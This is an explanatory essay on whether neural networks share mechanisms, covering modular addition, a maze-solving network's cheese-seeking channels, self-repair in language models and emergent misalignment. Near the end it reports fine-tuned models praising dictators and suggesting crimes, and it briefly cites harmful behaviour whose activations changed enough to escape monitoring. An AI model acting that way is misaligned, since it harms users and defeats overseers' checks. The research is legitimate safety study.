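XOR has so few possible inputs that several explanations can fit one network perfectly. Researchers have compared many separately trained networks on a slightly larger task, modular addition, in which a sum that reaches a fixed limit starts again from zero. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, because three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. The networks all compute exactly the same function, but researchers disagree about whether they share a mechanism.

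The dispute bears on the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism. If it is true, findings about one network apply to others trained on that task. Much of the disagreement about modular addition depends on whether "the same" refers to features, circuits or whole algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* says that discussions of the hypothesis rarely make this distinction.

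### The clock algorithm

A network could represent numbers as points along a line, like the marks on a slide rule, but it would then need an extra step to get from 13 back to 1. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a trained network instead placed the numbers on a circle, where the sum wraps around by itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues had worked out how a small network could add on such a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the procedure the clock algorithm and describe it in three steps:

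1. Place both numbers on a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the number $t$ has the angle $wt$, where $w$ is 30 degrees. The network represents it by two coordinates, $\cos(wt)$ and $\sin(wt)$. If we measure angles clockwise from twelve o'clock, these are the point's height above the centre and its distance to the right. The number 10 becomes (0.5, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1).
2. Add the angles. The network has only the coordinates, so it uses the formulas from trigonometry:

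$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. Score every possible answer $c$ by how closely its position matches the result, and choose the answer with the highest score:

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

For 10 and 3, step 2 gives (0.87, 0.5), the position of one o'clock. The answer 1 therefore scores 1. Its neighbours, 12 and 2, score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

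Step 2 multiplies coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, but an ordinary unit multiplies activations only by fixed weights. Attention, a part of transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), can help with this multiplication. It calculates from the tokens how strongly each one should affect the others, then multiplies activations by those strengths.

### The pizza algorithm

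Zhong and colleagues also trained a transformer in which all the attention strengths were equal and fixed, so that attention could no longer multiply one input by the other. The network still learned modular addition. They concluded that it used a different procedure, which they named the pizza algorithm:

1. Place both numbers on a circle, as before.
2. Find the midpoint between them by averaging their coordinates. For 10 and 3 this is (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle in the direction of half past twelve.
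3. Double the midpoint's angle. Half past twelve is at 15 degrees, and doubling that gives 30 degrees, the position of one o'clock.
4. Score the answers as before. The midpoint's distance from the centre now multiplies every score:

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The region nearest that line is a pair of opposite slices, so the network only has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint. Either slice gives the same sum, because doubling an angle turns a half turn into a full turn.

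For 10 and 3, the extra factor is |cos 105°|, or about 0.26, so the correct answer scores 0.26, compared with 1 under the clock algorithm. Its neighbours score 0.22. The sum 7 + 6 has the same answer, but 7 and 6 are close together on the circle, so the correct answer scores 0.97.

Using the midpoint to add works worst for numbers six hours apart. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4. The correct sums are 12 and 2, but every possible answer scores zero for both pairs.

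To double the angle, the network can use the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. Two units that turn negative sums into zero can produce an absolute value between them, since one passes on $x$ when it is positive and the other passes on $-x$ when $x$ is negative. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how a trained network does this with many more units. Each unit responds most strongly to midpoints in a direction set by its own angle $\phi$, and it favours answers according to twice that angle. If there were a unit for every possible $\phi$, their contributions would add up to an exact integral, apart from the factor for the midpoint's distance:

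$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]_+\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\frac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The trained network had 512 units divided among four circles. Each unit acted like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, and the total came within 3 to 5% of the integral.

### Several circles at once

Zhong and colleagues trained their networks to add numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping back to 0 after 58. The networks placed these numbers on several circles at once, in a different order on each. In Model A, the network with fixed attention, adding 1 moved a point 17 places around one circle, 3 around another and 44 around a third. The network added up the scores from all the circles.

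Using several circles fixes this weakness because two numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are rarely opposite on all of them. Numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the circle with steps of 17, where the correct answer scores only 0.03, but it scores 0.53 and 0.34 on the other two circles. If the three circles have equal weight, the correct answer totals 0.90 and the best wrong answer 0.82. That gap is enough to choose correctly, though a little noise could reverse the order.

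Using several circles helps the clock algorithm too. With 59 numbers on a single circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.994. With these three circles, the correct answer would score 3 and no wrong answer would score more than 1.94.

A twelve-hour clock needs another repair, because numbers six hours apart are opposite on every circle that keeps all twelve numbers separate. Zhong and colleagues found that trained networks also form "accompanying" circles, which place each number at twice its usual angle. The numbers 9 and 3 both land on six o'clock, so their midpoint is there too, and the point directly opposite is 12, the correct answer. Likewise, 10 and 4 both land on eight o'clock, opposite 2. The score from this second circle is

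$$-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

If the second circle has half the weight of the first, the correct answer's total score stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair of inputs. The combined scores then resemble those of the clock algorithm much more closely, which always gives the correct answer a score of 1.

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of Model A's circles, the model answered 32.8% of sums correctly. It answered 91.4% correctly with the three main circles, and 100% with those three and their accompanying circles.

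### Evidence that trained networks differ

Zhong and colleagues compared Model A with Model B, which had ordinary, learned attention. They isolated each of Model A's three main circles in turn and checked how well the two formulas matched the network's scores for all combinations of inputs and answers. The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance and the pizza formula about 99%. The clock formula still does fairly well because it differs from the pizza formula only by the factor that depends on $a-b$.

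*The Clock and the Pizza* also reports gradient symmetry, which measures how similarly an output score responds to small changes in the activations representing each input. The pizza algorithm adds the two inputs together first, so a small change to either has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The symmetry was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. Model A's figure is weak evidence for the pizza algorithm in particular, because a network with equal attention adds its inputs by design, but it counts against the clock algorithm, which has to multiply them.

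The better evidence for the pizza algorithm is that Model A's scores depended on how far apart the inputs were. With only one circle left, its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences, as the formula predicts, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with "distance irrelevance", which is near 0 if the correct answer's score depends mainly on the difference and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. It was 0.17 for Model A and 0.85 for Model B.

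To find out what determines the algorithm, they trained networks whose attention was a mixture of the two kinds:

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

Here $M$ holds the learned attention strengths, $J$ holds equal strengths, and $\alpha$, the attention rate, runs from 0 to 1. Networks with a low attention rate mostly showed signs of the pizza algorithm, and those with a high rate mostly showed signs of the clock algorithm. The transition was fairly sharp and came at a higher attention rate in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention. Networks near the transition may be hybrids that use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

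Many networks seemed to use neither algorithm. Only about a third of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers, met the researchers' standard for placing numbers on circles. Some had lines or looping curves instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* attributes these shapes to the way the plots were made. A plot showed a looping curve instead of a circle when its two axes came from different circles. If so, the apparent third mechanism was partly a result of how researchers chose their axes.

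Yip and colleagues found that, in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained only 86% of the variance in the complete output, while the clock formula explained 98%. They traced this to small contributions at doubled angles, which made up for the pizza algorithm's weak spot much as an accompanying circle does. Zhong and colleagues had thought that the accompanying circles played little part in Model A's final answers. A researcher could classify Yip and colleagues' network as a pizza by examining the main contribution from each circle, or as a clock by examining only the final scores.

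### One template for every network

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* defends universality by describing the networks more abstractly. It compares them to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a number is the product of factors with no common divisor greater than 1, the remainders after dividing by each factor determine the remainder after dividing by the number itself. Twelve, for example, is 3 × 4. On a clock face, the sum of 10 and 3 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, so it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. It also leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so it must be 1, 5 or 9. The answer is 1, the only number on both lists.

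Circles can also single out the correct answer. A circle on which each hour moves a third of a turn puts 1, 4, 7 and 10 at the same point, and one on which each hour moves a quarter of a turn puts 1, 5 and 9 at the same point. If we add the clock scores from these two circles, the correct answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

Because 59 is prime, the theorem can't divide the problem up this way. The networks' units instead respond to approximate groups of numbers. The responses of one set of units in Model A repeat every 3.93 numbers, so a unit that is active for one number is usually active for numbers about four away. Each circle favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and these sets overlap most at the correct answer.

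This account predicts that a network handling $n$ numbers can separate the correct answer clearly from the others with a number of circles proportional to the logarithm of $n$. In networks trained on problems with between 3 and 4,999 numbers, the number of circles grew roughly logarithmically. The researchers also replaced the units' responses with simple waves fitted to them, and in most training conditions the networks still answered every sum correctly.

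The paper compares its algorithm to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections. Programmers can write that search with different data structures, and on this view the clock and the pizza are likewise two ways of carrying out one template, though the paper acknowledges that they differ at a lower level. The template is quite permissive. The paper's proof that units respond to approximate groups works for any unit whose response is a regular wave, so it doesn't distinguish between ways of combining waves. The template does exclude a network that memorizes a table of sums.

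### A doughnut and its shadow

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that networks with fixed and learned attention have distinct circuits at all. Two numbers on two circles together need four coordinates:

$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa,\ \cos wb,\ \sin wb)$$

The set of all such points is a torus, shaped like the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth flattens the torus into a disc and gives twice the midpoint in the pizza algorithm. The pizza is therefore a projection of the torus.

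Whether a network uses the torus or the disc depends on its first layer of units after attention. Before a unit turns negative sums into zero, it computes roughly

$$\cos(wa+\phi_1)+\cos(wb+\phi_2)$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are set by training. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that if the two angles are equal in every unit, the activity of the whole group depends only on the midpoint. If they vary independently, the group keeps all four coordinates. Neither case produces the single circle of summed angles that the clock algorithm requires at this stage, so they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

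They then examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both Model A and Model B, two coordinates accounted for more than 99% of the variance within a group of first-layer units, and the points formed a disc. The network thought to use the clock algorithm therefore looked like one that used the pizza algorithm. They also trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each unit most. With both fixed and learned attention, the two numbers in a pair were mostly equal or close together. On a statistical measure that is zero for identical distributions, these two designs were 0.03 apart. Both were at least 0.17 from a design that received the two numbers side by side without combining them first, which usually formed a torus.

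This is good evidence that Model B is not a pure clock, but it doesn't mean the two designs are identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared gradient symmetry on the same kind of statistical measure and found that fixed and learned attention were almost 0.8 apart, although some individual networks could have belonged to either group. They also found that a few first-layer units in networks with learned attention responded partly to the sum of the inputs, as they would if the inputs had been multiplied. Learned attention seems to add a small amount of multiplication to what otherwise looks like the pizza algorithm.

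Treating a disc and a torus as the same kind of shape also hides the fact that a torus keeps apart some pairs of numbers that a disc merges. The pairs (9, 3) and (10, 4) are separate points on the torus, but flattening it into a disc puts both at the centre. This is why the pizza algorithm can't tell them apart on one circle.

### How many mechanisms there are

The count changes with the grain of the description, much as it does in the dispute over whether humans and octopuses have the same kind of brain state:

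| What the description includes | Do networks with fixed and learned attention share a mechanism? |
|---|---|
| Every weight | No, and hardly any two trained networks do |
| How a network combines two points on one circle | Only partly, since learned attention adds some multiplication |
| The shape of the first layer, counting a disc and a torus as one kind | Yes |
| Several circles that narrow down the answer together | Yes |
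| Only the sums | Yes, and so does a printed table of sums |

The number of algorithms depends on the level of detail used to describe them, and no level is neutral. Sun and Toneva argue that trying to define when two algorithms are equivalent without choosing a level of abstraction leads to pathological results. A similar choice arises in *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), which examined 30 networks that had learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. At one threshold for how well a set of units had to carry the relevant information, the smallest adequate set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These could be counted as three mechanisms or as one mechanism in three sizes.

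Differences in wiring can also mislead within a single network. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits looked specialized for different kinds of token, but connections found with one kind also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could find real differences, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the method detected both. So a difference in structure is evidence of two mechanisms only if it comes with a matching difference in what the circuits do.

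The most useful description for predicting behaviour is the coarsest one that still distinguishes systems that will behave differently in the situations of interest. An engineer who wants to know roughly how many circles a network needs to add numbers up to 1,000 can use the abstract template and ignore the difference between clock and pizza. The template is too coarse to predict which sums will go wrong after some of the circles are damaged, but the pizza formula identifies the vulnerable pairs of numbers.

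Modular addition is a poor test of whether a network's internals can predict its behaviour on new inputs, because there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers and a successful network gets them all right. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a better test, using many small transformers that learned to classify familiar data perfectly but behaved differently on unfamiliar kinds of data. The networks fell into clusters, each following a systematic rule, and their internal representations of familiar data helped predict which rule they would follow. This sometimes worked even when the network didn't rely on those representations to carry out the rule.

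### From sums to goals

These experiments don't show that a goal has several realizers, because the networks answer one sum at a time and don't adjust anything to bring about a condition. But a system with a goal might need to add hours. Suppose two medical programs aim to give a patient a dose every eight hours, and both reschedule when the patient takes one late. One uses the clock algorithm and the other uses the pizza algorithm with an accompanying circle. They have the same goal and behave alike, but if the accompanying circle fails, the pizza program can no longer work out the next dose after one at 2 o'clock, because the two numbers it must add, 2 and 8, are six hours apart. It can still add eight hours to 6 or 10 o'clock.

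As with the thermostat's comparator, examining either program's adding circuit wouldn't reveal the target, because the eight-hour interval is an input to the circuit. The circuit might also be used for quite different tasks, as addition circuits in language models are.

It is harder to show that two networks have the same goal than to show that they compute the same sums. Researchers can be certain that two networks compute the same function by checking every pair of numbers from 0 to 58, but they can't check every situation in which a medical program might have to choose between, say, keeping to its schedule and waiting for a doctor's approval.

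## A maze-solving network: a goal carried by many channels

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block in the top-right corner. In later tests with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the corner. Researchers call heading for the corner goal misgeneralization, because the network still navigates the maze well but goes to the wrong place.

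Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside the network for the goals behind this behaviour. The network has about 3.5 million parameters in 15 layers. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions (moving in one of four directions or staying put). It has no memory of earlier steps.

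### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner part at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so anyone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that knew three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were:

- from the cheese to the corner, in a straight line
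- from the fork to the cheese, in steps
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

The longer any of these distances was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

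It is odd that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese matters, because a mouse that planned efficiently would consider only the number of steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the pursuit. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with corner blocks of different sizes, the effect of distance was absent in three and reversed in one.

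Reaching the cheese counts as one of this network's goals, but only in a limited range of situations. The mouse can navigate new mazes, but it often doesn't go to cheese that is far from the corner.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that matches the layout of the maze image, so an activation in the top left of a channel mostly reflects the top left of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and found 11 in which positive activations appeared at the cheese's location and moved when the cheese did.

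To test whether the network uses these channels, the researchers patched all 11 with activations from a different maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry some information about the rest of the maze.

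A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, patching changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the position of the cheese differed and by 0.88% when it didn't. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. So the cheese's position mattered only for the chosen channels, but most of the effect of patching them didn't depend on it. The average may understate the effect, because it includes long corridors where the mouse has no real choice.

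The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the place where they wanted the mouse to go, and left the other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went towards that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was harder to steer the mouse to squares far from the route between its starting point and the corner.

To measure how well such edits work, they took the probability of each correct step on the way to a target square, $\pi_1$ to $\pi_n$, and calculated the geometric mean:

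$$P=\left(\pi_1\,\pi_2\cdots\pi_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average probability of 0.647 per step, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Because these probabilities multiply, the mouse's chance of following a ten-step route without a wrong move doubles from 1.3% to 2.6%.

Channel 55 therefore can't be the only part that matters. Editing more channels worked better than editing one, even when the one-channel edit was stronger. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better still, and Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. That is plausible, but the edit is also a crude imitation of cheese, because it sets one number per channel while real cheese produces a whole pattern. Patching in the activations of all 11 channels from a maze with real cheese on the target square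 would show how much of the gap is due to this simplification.

In an earlier forum post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) report that setting channel 55 to zero reduced cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly. The representation is redundant, since the other channels evidently carry enough information for the mouse to keep finding cheese. The channels differ somewhat in their effects. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 seemed to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. The network represents the cheese's position in multiple channels but not throughout, whereas the four-weight network spread its memories over all its weights.

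### A motive or a belief about where the cheese is

Turner and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation". A reader asked why they didn't call it a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that by "motivation" they meant whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a place, when that place is normally where the cheese is. By this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese is one way to change the motivation. The researcher added that every motivation must ultimately consist of operations that don't look like motivations.

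The reader still objected that editing beliefs would be a poor way to control a more capable agent. An agent that makes complicated plans might respond to a false belief in many ways, and no edit to its beliefs would reliably make it pet every cat it meets. The researchers agreed.

I think the experiments favour the reader's description. Holding a lit match under a thermostat's sensor turns off the heating, but it doesn't change the temperature set on the dial. Similarly, editing channel 55 changes where the network registers the cheese, and the mouse acts as it would if the cheese were there.

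Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers recorded the network's activations for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. The difference from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original place, and adding the difference instead of subtracting it had no effect. If the subtraction had weakened a general desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was, and adding the difference should have strengthened that desire. The subtraction seems mainly to keep information about the cheese from reaching the later layers, although in a few mazes the mouse behaved differently than it did when the cheese was actually absent.

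Mini and colleagues found a representation of the target and showed that the network uses it, but they didn't find what makes the later layers send the mouse towards the positive activations instead of away from them.

### Shard theory

The experiments grew out of shard theory, a proposal about how training produces goals. According to the theory, training gives a network several drives, or shards, rather than one fixed objective. Each shard becomes active in situations like those in which it earned reward. Shards are made of smaller circuits, which researchers may be able to influence one at a time.

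The theory did fairly well here. The cheese was always near the corner during training, so a cheese shard should be most active when cheese is near the corner, and the distance between the two was the best predictor of what the mouse would do. Before the project began, Turner had proposed testing whether straight-line distance matters after controlling for the number of steps, and in the main network it did. The researchers also found a pattern of activations that strengthened the mouse's tendency to go to the corner. When they added this pattern and hid the cheese at the same time, both edits had their usual effects, as they should if the drives toward the cheese and the corner are largely separate.

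Turner and colleagues also cited the results as evidence against the idea that training picks out whichever goal earns the most reward. The network learned to head for the corner, but that goal can't be the one that earns the most reward. The cheese could be on any of 25 squares there, and the mouse earned nothing until it reached the cheese. Another reader replied that hardly anyone holds the idea in such a strict form.

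The results are also compatible with a single goal that has several terms. A shopper who wants cheap food and a short trip will visit a discount shop only if it is close to the usual route. An observer might describe this as two drives that depend on context, or as a single trade-off between price and distance. Deciding between such descriptions for the mouse would require knowing how the network combines the pull of the cheese with the pull of the corner. Turner and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet understand how the later layers use any of the 11 channels. They also acknowledged that the cheese and the corner don't fully explain the mouse's behavior, because in some mazes it goes to neither.

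### An agent with goals in its weights

A similar search in another game succeeded only after the researcher examined the network's weights instead of its activations. *Searching for Goals* describes an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent is a transformer with about five million weights, rewarded for achievements such as gathering materials and making tools. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, as when mining iron requires a stone pickaxe. The researcher therefore expected the agent to represent instrumental goals, which are goals pursued as steps towards something else.

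Probes could predict the agent's next target from its activations with high accuracy. But probes given only the state of the game did about as well, because the state usually makes it clear what a sensible player would do next. Steering with the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue different targets.

The researcher then trained copies of the agent further, each on a single reward such as killing cows or making torches, while penalizing changes to the weights. For each copy, the researcher took the weights that had changed most and put their new values into the original agent. Changing between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1% of the total, was enough to make the original agent do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. The sets of weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons overlapped a good deal. Copying two sets at once usually gave the agent both tendencies.

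Changing these weights redirects the agent to different rewards, but that doesn't show that the original agent stored its goals there. The penalty encouraged small changes, and a small change can have a large effect. *Searching for Goals* interprets the agent's behaviour as a collection of reflexes tied to particular goals, and the new weights may only have strengthened some of those reflexes. It found no general planning ability that someone could aim at an arbitrary target.

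One likely reason for the contrast with the maze network is that the cheese's location changes from maze to maze. The network must therefore represent that location in its activations, where researchers can edit it. The rewards in Craftax are the same in every game, so the weights can produce suitable behaviour without any activation that represents the goal.

### Finding the target's location in a language model

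GPT-OSS-20B, the language model in the grid experiment described earlier, also had to represent a changing location. Arghal and colleagues decoded the goal square with a probe, and their average error was less than two squares, even in the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the agent's moves were optimal on the maps that the probe decoded. On average, 82.5% of the moves were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and don't show a lack of goal-directedness.

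The 57.9% is hard to interpret without knowing the rate expected by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to a target, so a mistaken move will often be right for a goal elsewhere. The moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one in nearly every condition, so the agent must have had better information than the probe recovered. This isn't surprising, since the full grid was still in its prompt.

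Decoding the target's location doesn't by itself show that the model has a goal of reaching it. The prompt marks the goal square, so a model could represent its location simply because the prompt contains it. The same probe also located the agent's own square, which isn't a goal. A useful control would be to tell the model to avoid the marked square. The probe would presumably still find the square, although the goal would now be the opposite. A decoded location is good evidence of a goal only if the agent tends to go there and does so because of the representation that the probe reads. The edits to channel 55 provide evidence of that causal link in the maze network, but the patching tests described earlier didn't provide it for GPT-OSS-20B.

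| Agent | What researchers could read | What changed the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Maze network | the position of the cheese, in 11 channels | editing one activation, with partial success |
| Craftax agent | the likely next target, but no better than from the game itself | copying 500 to 50,000 weights |
| GPT-OSS-20B | the rough location of the goal square | patching all layers at once |

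### Self-repair in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a mechanism that looks even more robust than redundant channels. When the researchers disabled one layer of a language model, later layers changed what they did. The experiments tested recall of facts, such as that Honus Wagner played baseball, and did not examine goals.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how many points a layer directly adds to the score of "baseball". In Chinchilla 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, disabling a layer usually lowered the score by less than that, even though this could also disrupt later layers that depend on its output. For attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70%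 of the loss.

McGrath and colleagues found two causes of self-repair. Sometimes a later attention layer added more points than before, which they named the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The other cause was reduced erasure, in which some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less once the answer had lost some of its support. Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

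A small example with invented scores shows why the two causes should be kept apart:

| | Points from the layer | Points from later layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, layer working | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Backup, layer disabled | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Erasure, layer working | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| Erasure, layer disabled | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases the layer had been adding 10 points and disabling it removes only 3, so 70% of the loss seems to have been repaired. Another part now supports the answer in the backup case, but nothing supports it in the erasure case.

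Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, in several model families. They found self-repair on ordinary text as well as on factual prompts, but it was incomplete and varied too much between tokens to fit a simple rule. Sometimes a model even did better without the head. They also found a third cause of self-repair. Before a model calculates its scores, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division magnifies what is left. This side effect of the arithmetic accounted for up to about 30% of the self-repair.

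### Backups and counterweights

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much of the rest is due to real backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how the small language model GPT-2 small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are largely responsible for producing "Mary". Disabling all three reduced the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 points out of 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Disabling both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers disabled the three main heads while holding the likely backups to their usual outputs, the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply.

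By contrast, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a matter of backups switching on. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and found that one or two units carried more than half of each verdict. Instead of just removing this signal, they reduced it in steps and measured the contributions of later parts. For 68 of the 81 directions they tested, the contribution followed a straight line:

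$$E(\lambda)=c+\gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed, while $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants for each direction. The output of a backup that switched on would stay flat until the signal became weak enough, then rise. In 52 of the 68 directions, $\gamma$ was negative, so the direction had been opposing the signal all along. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on GPT-2 small's name task did the same.

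The two accounts can describe the same head. For example, a head with $c = 0.7$ and $\gamma = -0.7$ contributes nothing when the signal is normal and 0.7 when the signal is absent. Gong and colleagues would call it a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight. For multiple realizability, the relevant test is whether the head's contribution without the signal is above zero. If it is, the head now supports the answer, whereas a head whose contribution has only become less negative just opposes the answer less.

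Real models probably contain both. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and attributed 0.51 of the 0.97 points of repair to backups. The 0.51 includes every change in the other layers and in most of the other heads, so some of it may come from reduced opposition.

Layers often oppose each other even when none has been disabled. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, and reverses more when the previous layer added more. Disabling a layer in such a model should also remove the next layer's correction, which would look like repair. This can't fully explain repair, because the GPT-2 models repair themselves but don't show the pattern.

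### Does self-repair show multiple realizability?

Some alignment researchers have argued that if a network can produce the same answer by another route after losing a layer, then the computation doesn't belong to any particular part, and explanations that trace behaviour to particular parts will be of limited use for safety. They also cite experiments in which a model's harmful behaviour stayed the same while its activations changed enough to escape monitoring.

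The argument doesn't separate the causes of self-repair. Two of them, reduced erasure and the effect of the division, involve no second route to the answer, so they can't be evidence that the answer has several realizers.

Real backups are better evidence, but mostly of redundancy. An aeroplane with two jet engines can fly on one, but both engines are of the same kind. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names on other kinds of text, and that they start doing so on the original task when they receive the input that the main heads normally get. They seem to do the same job in the same way from a different place in the network. Polger and Shapiro would require different kinds of mechanism for multiple realization, and these heads probably don't qualify, although someone who counts every head as a separate mechanism could disagree.

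Researchers can still trace behaviour to parts of a network that repairs itself. Gong and colleagues found the backups this way, once they disabled parts in combination. Disabling parts one at a time isn't enough, so a developer who removed a component that seemed to cause harmful behaviour would need to check whether another component had taken over.

It is also unclear whether any of this applies to goals. The mouse still sought cheese when channel 55 was set to zero, but the other ten channels were already tracking the cheese and may have kept doing so without compensating for the loss. Someone could test for compensation by disabling channel 55 and checking whether disabling channel 88 then does more harm than in the intact network.

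## Language models fine-tuned on harmful advice: one misalignment mechanism or several

Another way to look for several realizers is to train several networks in different ways to produce the same behaviour, then compare what changed inside them. Researchers can do this by fine-tuning, or further training a finished model, usually on a small set of examples.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and in 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when users in the training data requested the same code for a security course.

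Fine-tuning on bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Training on correct advice in the same fields didn't have this effect.

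Researchers have produced the same result in two other ways. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they inferred that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmless answers that it took to be false, about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

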